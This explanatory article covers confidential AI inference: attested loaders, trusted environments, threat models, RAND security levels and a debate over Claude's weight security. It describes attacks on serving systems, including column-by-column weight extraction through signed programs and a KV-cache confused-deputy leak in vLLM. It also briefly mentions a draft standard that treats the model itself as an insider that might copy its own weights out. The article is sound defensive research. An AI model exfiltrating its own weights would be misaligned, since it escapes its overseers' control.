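# Confidential AI inference with attested model loaders: protecting user data and model weights

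## What is confidential inference?

Confidential inference runs an AI model on a computer without letting the computer's operator read the text that users send or, if the model is secret, the model itself. *Inference* means running a trained model on an input (a prompt) to produce an output (an answer). The model consists mainly of its *weights*, the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Confidential inference keeps prompts, answers and weights encrypted everywhere except inside one isolated part of the machine, which must prove what software it is running before it receives any keys.

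Ordinary encryption protects data in transit over a network and at rest in storage, but not data in use, while a processor works on them. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body within the Linux Foundation, describes techniques for protecting the first two states as common and the protection of data in use as "the new frontier". Data in storage or on a network are easier to protect because nobody has to calculate with them there. A model turns the prompt into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer, and ordinary arithmetic needs those numbers unencrypted. So during every request, the prompt, the answer and the weights lie unencrypted in the machine's memory, even if they were encrypted on the way there. An administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's powers, can copy them.

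### Three parties and two secrets

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise patient records. The model it prefers belongs to a company that does not publish the weights and rents its machines from a cloud firm. The hospital is the *data owner*, the company is the *model owner* and the cloud firm is the *compute provider*. These roles come from Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), which calls the compute provider the service provider.

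The hospital wants to hide the records and summaries from the company and the cloud firm. The company wants to hide the weights and the architecture (the order and layout of the model's mathematical operations) from the hospital and the cloud firm. The cloud firm has no secret of its own in this exchange, but it wants to be able to give its customers evidence that it cannot see theirs. Worries like the hospital's already hold customers back. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites restrictions at JPMorgan, Citi and Goldman Sachs, and warnings in health care about HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy.

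One organisation can hold more than one of these roles. A developer with its own data centres is both model owner and compute provider. A bank that runs a licensed model in its own server room is both data owner and compute provider, so only the weights need to be hidden from it. A recent arrangement comes close to this second case. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), dated 2 December, announces that customers can run Anthropic's Claude models inside their own data centres. According to Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026), Amazon installs and manages the machines while the customer supplies the space and electricity. The model therefore runs in a building that the data owner controls. Infobae, citing TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic agreed partly because of a new generation of Amazon hardware, which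 Amazon claims gives operators no access to the chips.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat *confidential data* and *confidential weights* as independent goals, and a system can pursue either or both. The two goals need separate designs because prompts and weights move through the system differently. Prompts are small, arrive constantly from many senders, and require a response to be sent back. Weights are very large, come from a single owner, and never have to leave once they arrive.

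A system can protect the model weights but not the prompts. When a hospital sends records to such a system, its request is encrypted only until it reaches the cloud firm's front end, which decrypts it and forwards it to the isolated part of the machine. The cloud firm can read the records, so the hospital is in effect trusting the firm with them.

The reverse case is a service that runs openly published weights, such as those of Meta's Llama 3. Anyone can download them, so hiding them from the cloud firm would achieve nothing, and the only remaining aim is to protect user data. If an organisation trains the published model further on private data, however, it then owns weights worth hiding. Even with published weights, the hospital has reason to want proof that the service runs the software it expects and that this software does not secretly log the records. Without proof, it has to trust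 whoever supplied the software.

Protecting user data and model weights together is harder than protecting either alone, because some piece of software usually has to handle both unencrypted, and somebody has to choose that software. Huang and colleagues describe the problems with earlier approaches. Giving each client an isolated machine with a complete copy of the model is secure but takes far too much memory. Processing the prompt inside the isolated machine and generating the answer outside it saves memory, but exposes the model to the client and the answer to the cloud firm. Their own system, Talaria, adds a random mask M to the model's intermediate numbers E before an ordinary GPU multiplies them by the weights W. The GPU returns (E + M)W, and the isolated machine subtracts MW, which it can work out from values prepared in advance, to recover EW. Talaria assumes that the cloud firm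 may see the weights, so it would not suit the company in the hospital example, which distrusts its cloud firm.

### The machine and its sealed part

The model's arithmetic runs on an *accelerator*, a chip built for that work, such as a graphics processor (GPU), Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium. The machine's ordinary processor runs the operating system and the software that receives and queues requests. Cloud firms use software called a *hypervisor* to split one physical machine into separate virtual machines for several users. The hypervisor can normally read the memory of every virtual machine. The *host* is the machine and all its ordinary software outside the protected part. Designers of confidential inference generally assume that an attacker controls the host.

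A *trusted environment*, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE) or enclave, is an isolated area of a machine that can prove what code it runs. The rest of the machine cannot inspect its memory or execution. The isolation has to come from hardware, because a sufficiently privileged program could disable protection that relied only on software. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that in many designs, an encryption engine encrypts data before they go into memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. A compromised operating system then finds only ciphertext. The Confidential Computing Consortium also requires that outsiders cannot alter the data or the code. This matters as much as secrecy, because an attacker who could change the code could make it output the data.

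Some trusted environments hold a single program. A *confidential virtual machine* is a whole virtual machine run as a trusted environment, with its memory encrypted so that the hypervisor cannot read it. Existing software is easier to run this way than in a single-program environment, but the protected area then includes an entire operating system, which may contain security flaws.

Isolation alone does not help the hospital, which cannot see from a distance whether the sealed area exists or what runs in it. A *measurement* identifies the software and settings that were started. It is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte changes. *Attestation* is a signed statement, rooted in the hardware, that reports a machine's measurements to someone elsewhere. A *key service* (also KMS, keyserver or key broker) holds the decryption keys and releases them only to software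 whose attestation it accepts. The cloud firm can therefore keep the encrypted weights on its own disks for years, since the key goes only to an environment with the right measurement. Whoever writes the key service's rules decides which software counts as trusted.

Information can still leak through a *side channel*, which is timing, size, power use or memory access patterns rather than the data itself. For instance, the length of an encrypted answer reveals roughly how much the model wrote.

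### Why not compute on the encrypted data?

Homomorphic encryption would protect data during computation without any sealed area. The client encrypts the prompt, the server computes on the ciphertext, and only the client can decrypt the result. In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic dismissed it in a footnote as too immature for the scale and performance AI inference requires. The field has moved fast since then, so the claim is worth checking against newer measurements.

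In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a model with eight billion weights, small by current standards, on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The computation took 366.4 seconds on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, compared with 1,651.9 seconds on the same chip using an older way of packing the data into ciphertexts. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds on one H100 for the same model and prompt length, and 25.3 seconds on eight.

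Progress has been quick, but computing on encrypted data is still very slow. These times cover only processing the prompt, before any of the answer appears, and an H100 does the same step on unencrypted numbers in a small fraction of a second. Moreover, the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights.

Much of the overhead comes from the encryption scheme. CKKS, which both groups use, supports addition, multiplication and the rotation of packed numbers, so every other function in the model must be approximated with polynomials or iterative methods. Each multiplication uses up part of a ciphertext's capacity for further multiplications, and restoring that capacity requires a computationally intensive operation called bootstrapping. Ciphertexts are also large. According to figures in *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on encrypted inference across several GPUs, encryption expands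 the data for 1,024 tokens from about 2 MB to about 1.3 GB.

Methods that split the secret among several machines, so that no single one can read it, are also slow. BumbleBee, which combines such splitting with homomorphic encryption, takes about eight minutes per token on a model with seven billion weights, according to *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026). In earlier benchmarks cited in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), trusted environments added less than 7% overhead. That figure depends heavily on the hardware and the workload, but no plausible difference in either would raise the overhead to minutes per token.

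Homomorphic encryption and trusted environments also protect different things. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public and assume a server that follows the protocol honestly, so their system would protect the hospital's data but not the model owner's weights. Homomorphic encryption by itself also doesn't prove that the server ran the right computation. Its advantage is that the prompt's secrecy rests on mathematics, whereas a trusted environment depends on the security of its chip. It is now an option for someone who distrusts the chip makers and can wait half a minute or more for a small model to process a paragraph, but not for a commercial service built on a large model.

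### The 2025 report and the loader

Pattern Labs, an AI security company since renamed Irregular, and Anthropic published their report in June 2025. It contains design principles, a reference design and a catalogue of risks. It covers the weights only while the model is running, so an insecure backup elsewhere could still expose them. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), a post of 18 June, accompanied the report and described a system the company was building on this design for its own use. Anthropic cautioned that "we're still early in this work and it is too soon to forecast" which designs or features might come of it.

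A year later, confidential computing was still a high priority for Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. In the abstract of a conference talk, Clinton (2026) called it "the control that protects the control", arguing that defenders will come to rely on powerful models to find security bugs and would lose that advantage overnight if the weights leaked. He was describing his priorities, which is little evidence of what Anthropic had running by then. Other developers have worked on protecting user data. Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (Bloomberg, November 2026) that OpenAI was alpha-testing a service that would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI itself during processing.

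The central idea of the 2025 design is to keep the trusted part small. The software that serves a large model is extensive and changes often, so checking all of it after every change would be impractical. Anthropic therefore leaves most of it outside the trusted environment, where it handles only ciphertext, and puts a small program called the *loader* inside. The loader decrypts prompts and weights, passes them to the accelerator, and encrypts the results before they leave. The rest of the serving software can send the loader requests but has no access to what it decrypts, so according to Anthropic, confidentiality holds whatever the rest of the system does, provided the loader runs correctly. The loader is not tied to one model, so it can serve many, and it contains no secrets, so its owner can show the code to outsiders. The design also suits the hardware of the time, since not all accelerators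 fully supported confidential computing and a trusted program on the processor's side could partly make up for this.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also use "loader" for the ordinary host program that starts the trusted environment. That program is untrusted, so *launcher* is a safer name for it. The attested loader protects only part of a prompt's path. In Anthropic's system, a separate server turns the text into tokens before the loader receives it, and that server also handles the text unencrypted. Anthropic called that server's security equally important but did not cover it in the post. Even a faultless loader would therefore protect the hospital's records at only one of the two points where Anthropic's software has to read them.

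## Which attackers is the design meant to stop?

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume the attacker has complete control of every machine and virtual machine in the inference system, including the host that runs the trusted environment, and of every network and storage bucket around it. Even then, the design must keep the data inside the trusted environment secret and preserve the integrity of the code that handles that data.

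An attacker could reach that position by hacking the host or by working for the company that runs it. When several parties are involved, one of them may already be there. The cloud firm in the hospital example controls its own machines from the first day. Under the threat model, each party treats the other two as attackers. A party can do this without thinking the others dishonest, simply because it wants more assurance than a promise.

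An attacker who controls the host can start a doctored copy of the loader in place of the real one, or intercept and alter messages between the loader and the outside world. The attacker can also steal the encrypted weights and store them for years in case the key leaks or the encryption fails. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also worry about attacks on the computers engineers use to build the loader, since malicious code inserted there would end up inside the trusted environment, where the weights and prompts are unencrypted.

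The attacker can also switch the machine off, which the design does not prevent. The same holds for commercial products. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which covers confidential virtual machines that use the company's GPUs, the operator can still cut the power, block the network or refuse to start the machine.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic take a modest standard of protection from the Confidential Computing Consortium. Reading the protected data should be "not an economically or logically viable attack during execution" for whoever owns, operates or has taken over the machine. By this standard, an attack that costs more than the secret is worth counts as stopped, as a million-dollar attack on one patient's records would. The standard is hard to meet for AI models because their weights are worth so much. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4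 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense, so a million-dollar attack would be a cheap way to obtain a leading model.

### Attacker by attacker

The table applies this threat model to seven attackers. The middle column is for a system with all the hardware protections that Pattern Labs and Anthropic ask for, and a key service that the cloud provider does not control. The right-hand column is for a system with only what Anthropic described in its June 2025 post. The verdicts cover the loader and the weights and prompts it handles, but not the separate server that turns text into tokens.

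| Attacker | Does the ideal design stop them? | Does the system described in June 2025? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside intruder who takes over the host's serving software | Yes, unless the loader has an exploitable bug | Yes, on the same condition, provided the intruder does not also capture the hypervisor |
| Rogue employee of the model owner | Mostly, but not one who can change the key service's rules | Partly: several engineers review the code, but whoever controls the key service remains trusted |
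| Cloud administrator | Yes | Only one who cannot alter the hypervisor or touch the hardware |
| Malicious hypervisor | Yes, through hardware memory encryption | No |
| Person with physical access | Partly: memory encryption defeats some physical attacks | No, the data centre's own security has to |
| Chip vendor | No | No |
| Ordinary user of the service | From reading weights or other people's prompts directly, yes; from learning about the model through its answers, no | The same |

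The two systems differ mainly in how they handle the hypervisor and physical access. In the ideal design, hardware encryption protects memory from both a hostile hypervisor and a thief who removes a memory module. In Anthropic's system, the loader runs in a separate virtual machine that the hypervisor isolates from the rest of the system, so whoever controls the hypervisor can remove that isolation.

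The loader has to pass data to the accelerator through the host's memory, and Anthropic says the features needed to share encrypted memory with an accelerator were not well established in June 2025. Until they are, Anthropic relies on its compute providers to secure the physical data centre and the hypervisor software.

This is a large concession because it treats the compute provider as a trusted party rather than a possible attacker. The loader still protects against an intruder in the serving software or a bad change by one of Anthropic's own engineers, which may well be the more likely dangers. But a hospital that wanted proof that the cloud firm could not read its records would have only the firm's assurance. Some assurances are better than others. Amazon, for example, designed its Nitro system, the hardware and hypervisor under its virtual machines, to give its operators no access to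 customers' data. It repeats this guarantee in its service terms, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a third party has verified it. They also say that outsiders usually have difficulty checking such claims.

Better accelerators would help more against an attacker who controls the hypervisor than against one with physical access. NVIDIA says its technology keeps a host administrator from reading the protected memory, but does not claim to protect against physical attacks or side channels. Researchers have carried out physical attacks on the memory encryption of current server processors. NVIDIA also excludes vulnerable code inside the confidential virtual machine and a compromised administrator of the key service, so even a system built from the right parts would depend on physical security, secure code and honest key management.

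The chip vendor remains trusted in both systems because its hardware signs the attestation. A vendor that kept a copy of the signing key, or a thief who stole it, could vouch for a machine running any software, and the design includes no independent check on the vendor. Ordinary users could also try to reconstruct the model from the answers they receive. Pattern Labs and Anthropic ask for defences against this, but a trusted environment cannot supply them because its purpose is to send answers to users.

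### Flawed parts and faulty assembly

Pattern Labs and Anthropic sort the risks by their source. *Systemic risks* are flaws in the components that a confidential inference system relies on. *Introduced risks* are mistakes by the people who design, build or configure the system, and they can make it insecure even if every component is sound.

Systemic risks include bugs in the hypervisor and tampering in the supply chain. A hypervisor bug might let an attacker break out of one virtual machine into the host or into another customer's virtual machine, or forge the signature on an attestation. A supply-chain attacker might alter a server on its way to the data centre, or plant a flaw in the vendor's source code. The builders of an inference system can do little about such faults except watch for published vulnerabilities and install patches quickly. For models that need the highest security,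 Pattern Labs and Anthropic repeat RAND's advice that the owner employ experts to look for unknown vulnerabilities in the components.

Debug mode is a simple example of an introduced risk. Engineers use it to watch a program while it runs, and an attacker can do the same if the builders leave it available for the trusted environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that if the environment can decrypt the weights in debug mode, it is probably possible to decrypt them outside the environment as well. A bug in the loader's code is a less obvious example. The loader contains small programs for contacting outside services, such as the key service. An attacker who controls the host can pose as one of these services and send a malformed reply, and a flaw in the code that reads the reply could let the attacker run commands inside the trusted environment. The remedies are security reviews, simulated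 attacks and several layers of defence, so that a single mistake is not enough for an attack to succeed.

The division helps builders see which faults they can fix themselves, but it isn't clean, because the harm a systemic flaw does depends on the design around it. Suppose a bug lets an attacker take over the hypervisor. If the processor encrypts the loader's memory, the attacker still has to defeat the encryption, but if the hypervisor provides the isolation, as in the system Anthropic described, the bug exposes everything the loader holds.

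### RAND's security levels

A model owner also has to decide how strong an attacker to plan for. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a scale of five security levels (SL1 to SL5), based partly on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level is defined by the attackers that a system could probably withstand. SL1 covers amateurs, SL2 covers professionals who make opportunistic attempts, and SL3 covers criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.

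SL4 is meant to stop standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, the kind that the most capable countries can mount more than a hundred times a year. SL5 is meant to stop the handful of operations that those countries give top priority. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

Confidential computing enters the scale at SL4, with the qualification "when available". Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise what RAND asks of a trusted environment at SL4 and SL5:

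- It must include protection against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights must be generated and stored inside it, without anyone outside learning it.
- Its code must be fixed in advance, audited and signed, and the audit must establish that the code uses the weights only for the AI workload and does not leak them.

The system Anthropic described comes close to meeting the requirement on code, since several engineers review each program before it is signed. It does not meet the requirement on physical attacks. The requirement on keys is harder to judge because Anthropic does not say whether its key service runs inside a trusted environment, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reading of RAND would require.

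Meeting all three would still not be enough for SL4. RAND's list for that level also includes hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight storage, an advanced programme against insider threats and four independent layers of security. For SL5, RAND lists eight layers and weight storage on a completely isolated network. RAND judged SL5 impossible at the time and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

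It is uncertain how much any of this would achieve. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, although RAND described it in mid-2024 as not yet ready for production.

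The most detailed later work on SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that wants AI companies to be able to reach the level by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), appeared in March 2026 and credits contributors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular, among others. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, a budget of up to a billion dollars, and years to spend on one operation. It also counts the AI model itself as a possible insider that might try to copy its own weights out, but contains no measures specific to that threat.

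Thiergart and colleagues propose moving most of the trust from the host's processor to the accelerator. Only the accelerator would decrypt incoming data, and it would encrypt the results before the host could access them. It would also block the host from reaching its memory, whatever software the host was running, and resist physical tampering. Connections between accelerators would be encrypted too. Such a chip would do much of what Anthropic's loader does on the processor, and an attacker who controlled the hypervisor would gain little.

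According to the draft, commercial chips fall short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs rely on a trusted environment in the CPU to isolate memory and check code, rather than doing so themselves, and commercial threat models leave out physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues urge AI companies to approach chip makers early because hardware security features take years to develop.

They also identify a gap that matters for any loader that runs only approved programs. In what they call a composition attack, the attacker extracts data by combining several operations, each of which is authorised. Signing each program does not prevent this, because the harm comes from the combination. One possible answer is for the accelerator to attest to the sequence of tasks as well as the individual programs, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Another is to merge many small operations into larger units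 and verify that no combination of those units can leak data. This does not require the chip maker's help but may make the software more complicated.

The draft would not help the hospital, because it describes a network with no connection to the outside world, meant for training, research and internal use at a company whose models are close to automating AI research. The machines that hold the weights sit in separate zones, each inside a single building, with a physical limit on how much data can leave. A service that answers the public over the internet cannot work that way. RAND had already said in 2024 that serving customers at SL5 would need more research. It recommended developing a device with an interface made for machine learning, similar to a hardware security module, which is a sealed unit that uses keys without revealing them. The loader is a similar idea in software, so it is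 better seen as a step towards SL4 for a public service than as a way to reach SL5.

### Are weights secure if the compute provider can reach them?

In October and November 2025, users of the discussion forum LessWrong argued over whether Anthropic could claim that its weights were secure while executives at its cloud providers had access to the machines. The argument concerned Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. For models that require its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal the weights, and it listed corporate espionage teams among those attackers.

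Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, made the fullest case that an espionage team at a cloud firm could probably take Claude's weights, and that Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its security commitments. Amazon and Google offered Claude in many regions, and Microsoft was about to, so the weights had to be in many ordinary data centres. An executive at one of those firms could get a team to the machines by having someone edit an access log, or could redirect a new copy of the model to a machine the team controlled. It is extremely difficult to stop someone with unlimited physical access from reading the decrypted weights in a machine's memory, and most of the protections in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's report were not standard practice in data centres.

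He did not think such a theft was likely. He estimated a chance of about 50% that at least one of the three firms had a team capable of it, and about 6% that any of them would find an attempt worth the risk within a year. He objected that Anthropic was not doing something it had promised in its policy, though he did not call its choice especially reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment, and that he could not discuss particular partnerships. He later pointed to the policy's 14 May 2025 update, which had excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers covered. The policy defines these as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, argued that trusted people at a partner company can count as insiders, as employees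 can. Any company struggles to defend itself against people it has given access, and it has its own reasons to limit their number and vet them. His main worry about models at this level was terrorists acting alone or in small groups. He doubted that cloud firms had teams for stealing from their partners or that executives would approve of such theft.

Others on the forum made a more general defence. They argued that cloud customers rarely have technical guarantees against the firm itself and rely instead on guards, audits and other controls. Some of these firms run computers for the American government's top secret work, so it would be odd to assume that they cannot control their own staff. On this view, the possibility of physical access does not show that theft would be easy, and critics have to explain why the existing controls would fail.

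Habryka has the better argument about the policy's wording. He said everyone he had asked outside Anthropic took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic, and he estimated that the wider reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of 50 to 100. Karnofsky disputed that estimate because he did not think thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. But he then said he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights themselves, whereas the policy refers to access to the systems that process them. On his narrower reading, a cloud executive without authorised access is not an excluded insider, so could belong to one of the espionage teams that Anthropic had promised to withstand. Karnofsky guessed that such a person would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, but said he was not confident.

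Neither side published evidence that could settle whether the weights were safe in practice. Anthropic's post of June 2025 supports part of Habryka's case, since it says that the loader system would rely on compute providers for physical and hypervisor security. The post doesn't show how well the providers guarded the machines or whether a theft would go unnoticed. On this basis, Anthropic could claim that the weights were protected against many attackers as long as its compute providers were honest and competent. Karnofsky said he would press for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a rewrite built around a safety roadmap and risk reports, replaced the disputed version on 24 February 2026.

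## What happens to a request and to the weights inside the loader?

The *API server*, as Anthropic calls it, turns prompts into tokens. The *inference server* sits between the API server and the loader, organises the model's work, and runs mostly outside the trusted environment.

### The path of a request

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example sends a patient's record to Claude and asks for a summary.

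1. The record is already ciphertext when it reaches Anthropic. If the hospital's own software encrypted it, nobody outside the hospital can read it yet. If a gateway further along the route did so, the gateway's operator can read it too.
2. The API server decrypts the record. Whoever controls that server can now read it.
3. The API server turns the text into tokens and runs most of the logic behind the request. The record is no safer as tokens, because each token is the number of an entry in a fixed vocabulary, and anyone with the vocabulary can turn the numbers back into text.
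4. The API server encrypts the tokens and sends them on. Nobody can read them on the way, although the API server has already handled the text.
5. The inference server receives the ciphertext and decides when to run the request. It has no key, so an intruder who takes it over can't read the record.
6. The loader decrypts the tokens and sends them to the accelerator. The loader and the chip now hold the record unencrypted, so someone who controls the hypervisor or taps the connection to the chip could read it.
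7. The inference server asks the loader to run the model on the accelerator, which produces the summary one token at a time. The people who could read the record in the previous step could also read the summary.
8. The loader encrypts the summary and returns it to the inference server, which passes it through the API server to the hospital. The API server presumably decrypts it to turn the tokens back into text, so whoever controls that server can read the summary as well.

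The loader alone therefore does not hide prompts from whoever runs the API server, which in this system is Anthropic. The company says its design is meant to decrypt customer data only where "enhanced hardware-based security controls" apply. This suggests that the API server would have its own protection, but the post doesn't describe any. Putting the API server in a trusted environment would be of limited help, because the server runs most of the logic behind each request, and the loader design tries to keep such large, changing software out of the trusted part.

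Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe an end-to-end option, in which the client encrypts the prompt so that only the trusted environment can decrypt it. They give two ways to do this. In the first, the environment sends the client an attestation containing a public key, and the client checks the attestation before encrypting the prompt with that key. In the second, the client encrypts the prompt through a key service whose rules allow only the attested environment to decrypt it, so the client must also trust whoever can change those rules.

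With either method, every server between the hospital and the trusted environment only forwards ciphertext. Turning the text into tokens, and any other step that requires reading the prompt, must therefore move to the hospital's computers or into the trusted environment. This keeps the hospital's prompts private from Anthropic as well as from the cloud firm, but it requires a larger trusted program or more software on the hospital's side.

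### The path of the weights

The weights take a simpler route that doesn't pass through the API server. Most models come out of training with unencrypted weights. To protect these, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner either harden the training machines and destroy the unencrypted weights once an encrypted version exists, or train the model inside a trusted environment.

The encrypted weights can sit in ordinary cloud storage. Programs on the host copy them into the trusted environment, where the loader obtains the key by proving what software it is and decrypts the weights for use on the accelerator. According to Anthropic, the weights are "never released from there". The loader protects the weights more completely than the prompts because no software elsewhere in the serving system has to read the weights.

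Because the weights never need to leave the machine, the owner can also restrict how much data does. Anthropic mentions an additional limit of this kind as a possible later safeguard. At one megabyte per second, an intruder would need more than eleven days to send out a model with a trillion one-byte weights, while an ordinary answer would take a fraction of a second. Anthropic also suggests that the loader might refuse to run a request not signed by a safety classifier, a program that checks for misuse.

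### A virtual accelerator that runs only signed programs

An ordinary accelerator runs the programs that its host computer sends. Anthropic's loader runs in a separate virtual machine and appears to the inference server as a "virtual accelerator". The server sends it programs and data and gets results back, as it would with a chip, but the data and results are encrypted.

One loader can serve many models because the programs contain the details of each model's architecture. A new model may need new programs but should not need a new loader.

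The same flexibility would be dangerous if the loader ran every program it received. A normal program combines numbers derived from the prompt with the weights and returns the result. An attacker who took over the inference server could instead send a program that copied the weights into its output. The loader would encrypt this output like any other answer and send it to whoever made the request, who might be the attacker. With enough requests, the attacker could collect the whole model.

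Anthropic's loader therefore accepts only programs signed by the company's secure continuous integration server, which builds the code. The signature is meant to guarantee that several engineers have reviewed the code. An intruder in the inference server can still choose among the signed programs but can't add a new one.

Signing small operations one by one could still let an attacker extract the weights. For example, reviewers would rightly judge a program to be ordinary matrix multiplication if it computes **y** = W**x**, where W is a table of weights and **x** is a list of numbers. But an attacker who can choose **x** could set its first entry to 1 and the rest to 0, which makes **y** equal to the first column of W. Moving the 1 to the second position gives the second column, and so on. Copying a table with 8,192 columns this way would take 8,192 calls.

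This is a simple composition attack, and the draft SL5 standard's idea of merging operations into larger units would help against it. If the smallest signed program were a complete pass through the model, from the input tokens to the next output token, the attacker couldn't supply **x** directly, because **x** would always come from an earlier layer. The strength of the protection depends heavily on how large the signed programs are, which Anthropic does not say.

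### Does confidentiality hold whatever the rest of the system does?

Anthropic's claim that confidentiality holds "*no matter what the rest of the system does*" assumes that the loader runs correctly. An experiment on a different serving system shows how much correct operation requires.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, attacked vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. As a model generates an answer, it stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens in a *KV cache* to avoid recalculating them. vLLM divides this cache into blocks of GPU memory and records which blocks belong to each request. The researchers used a known bug in versions before 0.8.0 to replace the function that looks up this record with one that always returned the first request's blocks.

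They then simulated two users, Alice and Bob, who introduced themselves to the model at the same time. Both received a reply that began "Hello, Alice!" The GPU had run only its normal programs, but on the wrong memory. Security researchers call this a *confused deputy* attack, in which an untrusted program gets a trusted one to misuse its access.

Neither signature checks nor encryption would have stopped the attack. In a loader system, the compromised inference server would instruct the loader to use Alice's memory blocks for Bob's request, without ever seeing her data. The loader would then encrypt the result as Bob's answer. If Bob were the attacker, he could decrypt it as usual.

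This does not strictly refute Anthropic's claim, since one can define a correct loader as one that also keeps users' data separate. But Anthropic lists only two jobs for its loader: decrypting data for the accelerator, and calling the accelerator and returning encrypted results. A loader that did only those jobs and checked signatures could still leak one user's prompt to another.

Shi and colleagues built GIFT, a system that does the extra checking. Its GIFT-CC version also protects against a hostile host. It puts a small monitor in a confidential virtual machine with sole control of the GPU, and leaves vLLM outside. Users' devices turn prompts into tokens and encrypt them with a separate key for each user, so GIFT-CC has no equivalent of Anthropic's API server, which reads the text.

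The monitor runs only registered GPU programs and records which user owns each part of the GPU's memory. Before it starts a program, it applies a rule that the developers prepared by studying how data move through that program. For example, one program adds the same list of weights to every row of a table with B rows and H columns, where each row belongs to one user. The monitor checks that the list consists of weights, looks up the owner of each row, and assigns the matching output row to the same user. This takes 2B + 1 steps, whereas tracking every number through every instruction would take 7 × B × H. For 64 rows and 8,192 columns, that is 129 steps instead of about 3.7 million, and the processor can do them while the GPU is busy with earlier work.

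If a program would mix two users' data, the monitor does not start it. When results leave the GPU, the monitor encrypts them with the recorded owner's key, regardless of vLLM's request. If one program read Alice's cache while another overwrote it with Bob's data, the record would name the wrong owner. To prevent this, the monitor waits until one program has finished with a piece of memory before starting a conflicting one.

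GIFT was designed to separate users, and Shi and colleagues do not claim that it stops the column-by-column theft of weights. It probably would not, because the monitor would treat the product of the attacker's own list **x** and the model's weights as the attacker's data, encrypt it with the attacker's key, and release it. A loader that protects both prompts and weights would need to separate users and also prevent anyone from feeding chosen numbers into the middle of the model.

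GIFT and Anthropic's design promise only confidentiality, not correct answers. GIFT encrypts each token separately, with a random number added so that repeated words look different. Separate encryption lets vLLM split and extend prompts it cannot read, but a compromised vLLM could presumably also leave tokens out. Shi and colleagues exclude such tampering because they assume users would notice badly degraded answers. That assumption is optimistic for the hospital, where a summary that omitted one drug allergy might look normal.

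For the system Anthropic described, the claim depends on at least these conditions:

- The key service gives keys only to the genuine loader, with debugging switched off.
- No bug in the loader lets an attacker take control of it with malformed data.
- The build server is secure, and the reviewers notice harmful programs before it signs them.
- The signed programs are safe in any order and with any inputs an attacker can choose.
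- The loader keeps each user's data out of everyone else's results.
- The compute provider secures the hypervisor and the physical machine.
- For prompts, the API server is as secure as the loader.

Careful engineering of the loader and its programs can greatly reduce bugs, unsafe combinations and mix-ups between users, but it can't make up for a compromised hypervisor or an API server that leaks prompts before the loader receives them.

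### A small loader or the whole serving engine?

The conditions above are easier to check if the loader is small and seldom changes. Keeping it generic helps with both, since a loader written for one model would need a new review whenever the architecture changed. The loader also must not contain secrets, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain, because the trusted environment normally starts from an unencrypted file, and anyone who runs the host can read its contents.

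The main alternative is to put the entire serving engine inside the trusted environment. NVIDIA's reference architecture, last updated on 1 June 2026, takes this approach for companies that want to run a proprietary model on machines they control. Its *Architecture Summary* places vLLM, Triton or another model server in a confidential virtual machine. Any other component that can read the weights, prompts, answers, KV cache or request metadata must also be inside an attested boundary. Cohere's *Security Model* sets a similar boundary for its encrypted service, around a confidential virtual machine and an attested NVIDIA GPU.

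This approach is convenient because the engine can stay largely unchanged. NVIDIA advertises a related container-based setup as "lift-and-shift", meaning that customers need not rewrite their AI applications. The approach also suits end-to-end encryption because an engine such as vLLM can turn text into tokens itself. The hospital could therefore send an encrypted record straight to the confidential virtual machine without a separate server reading it first.

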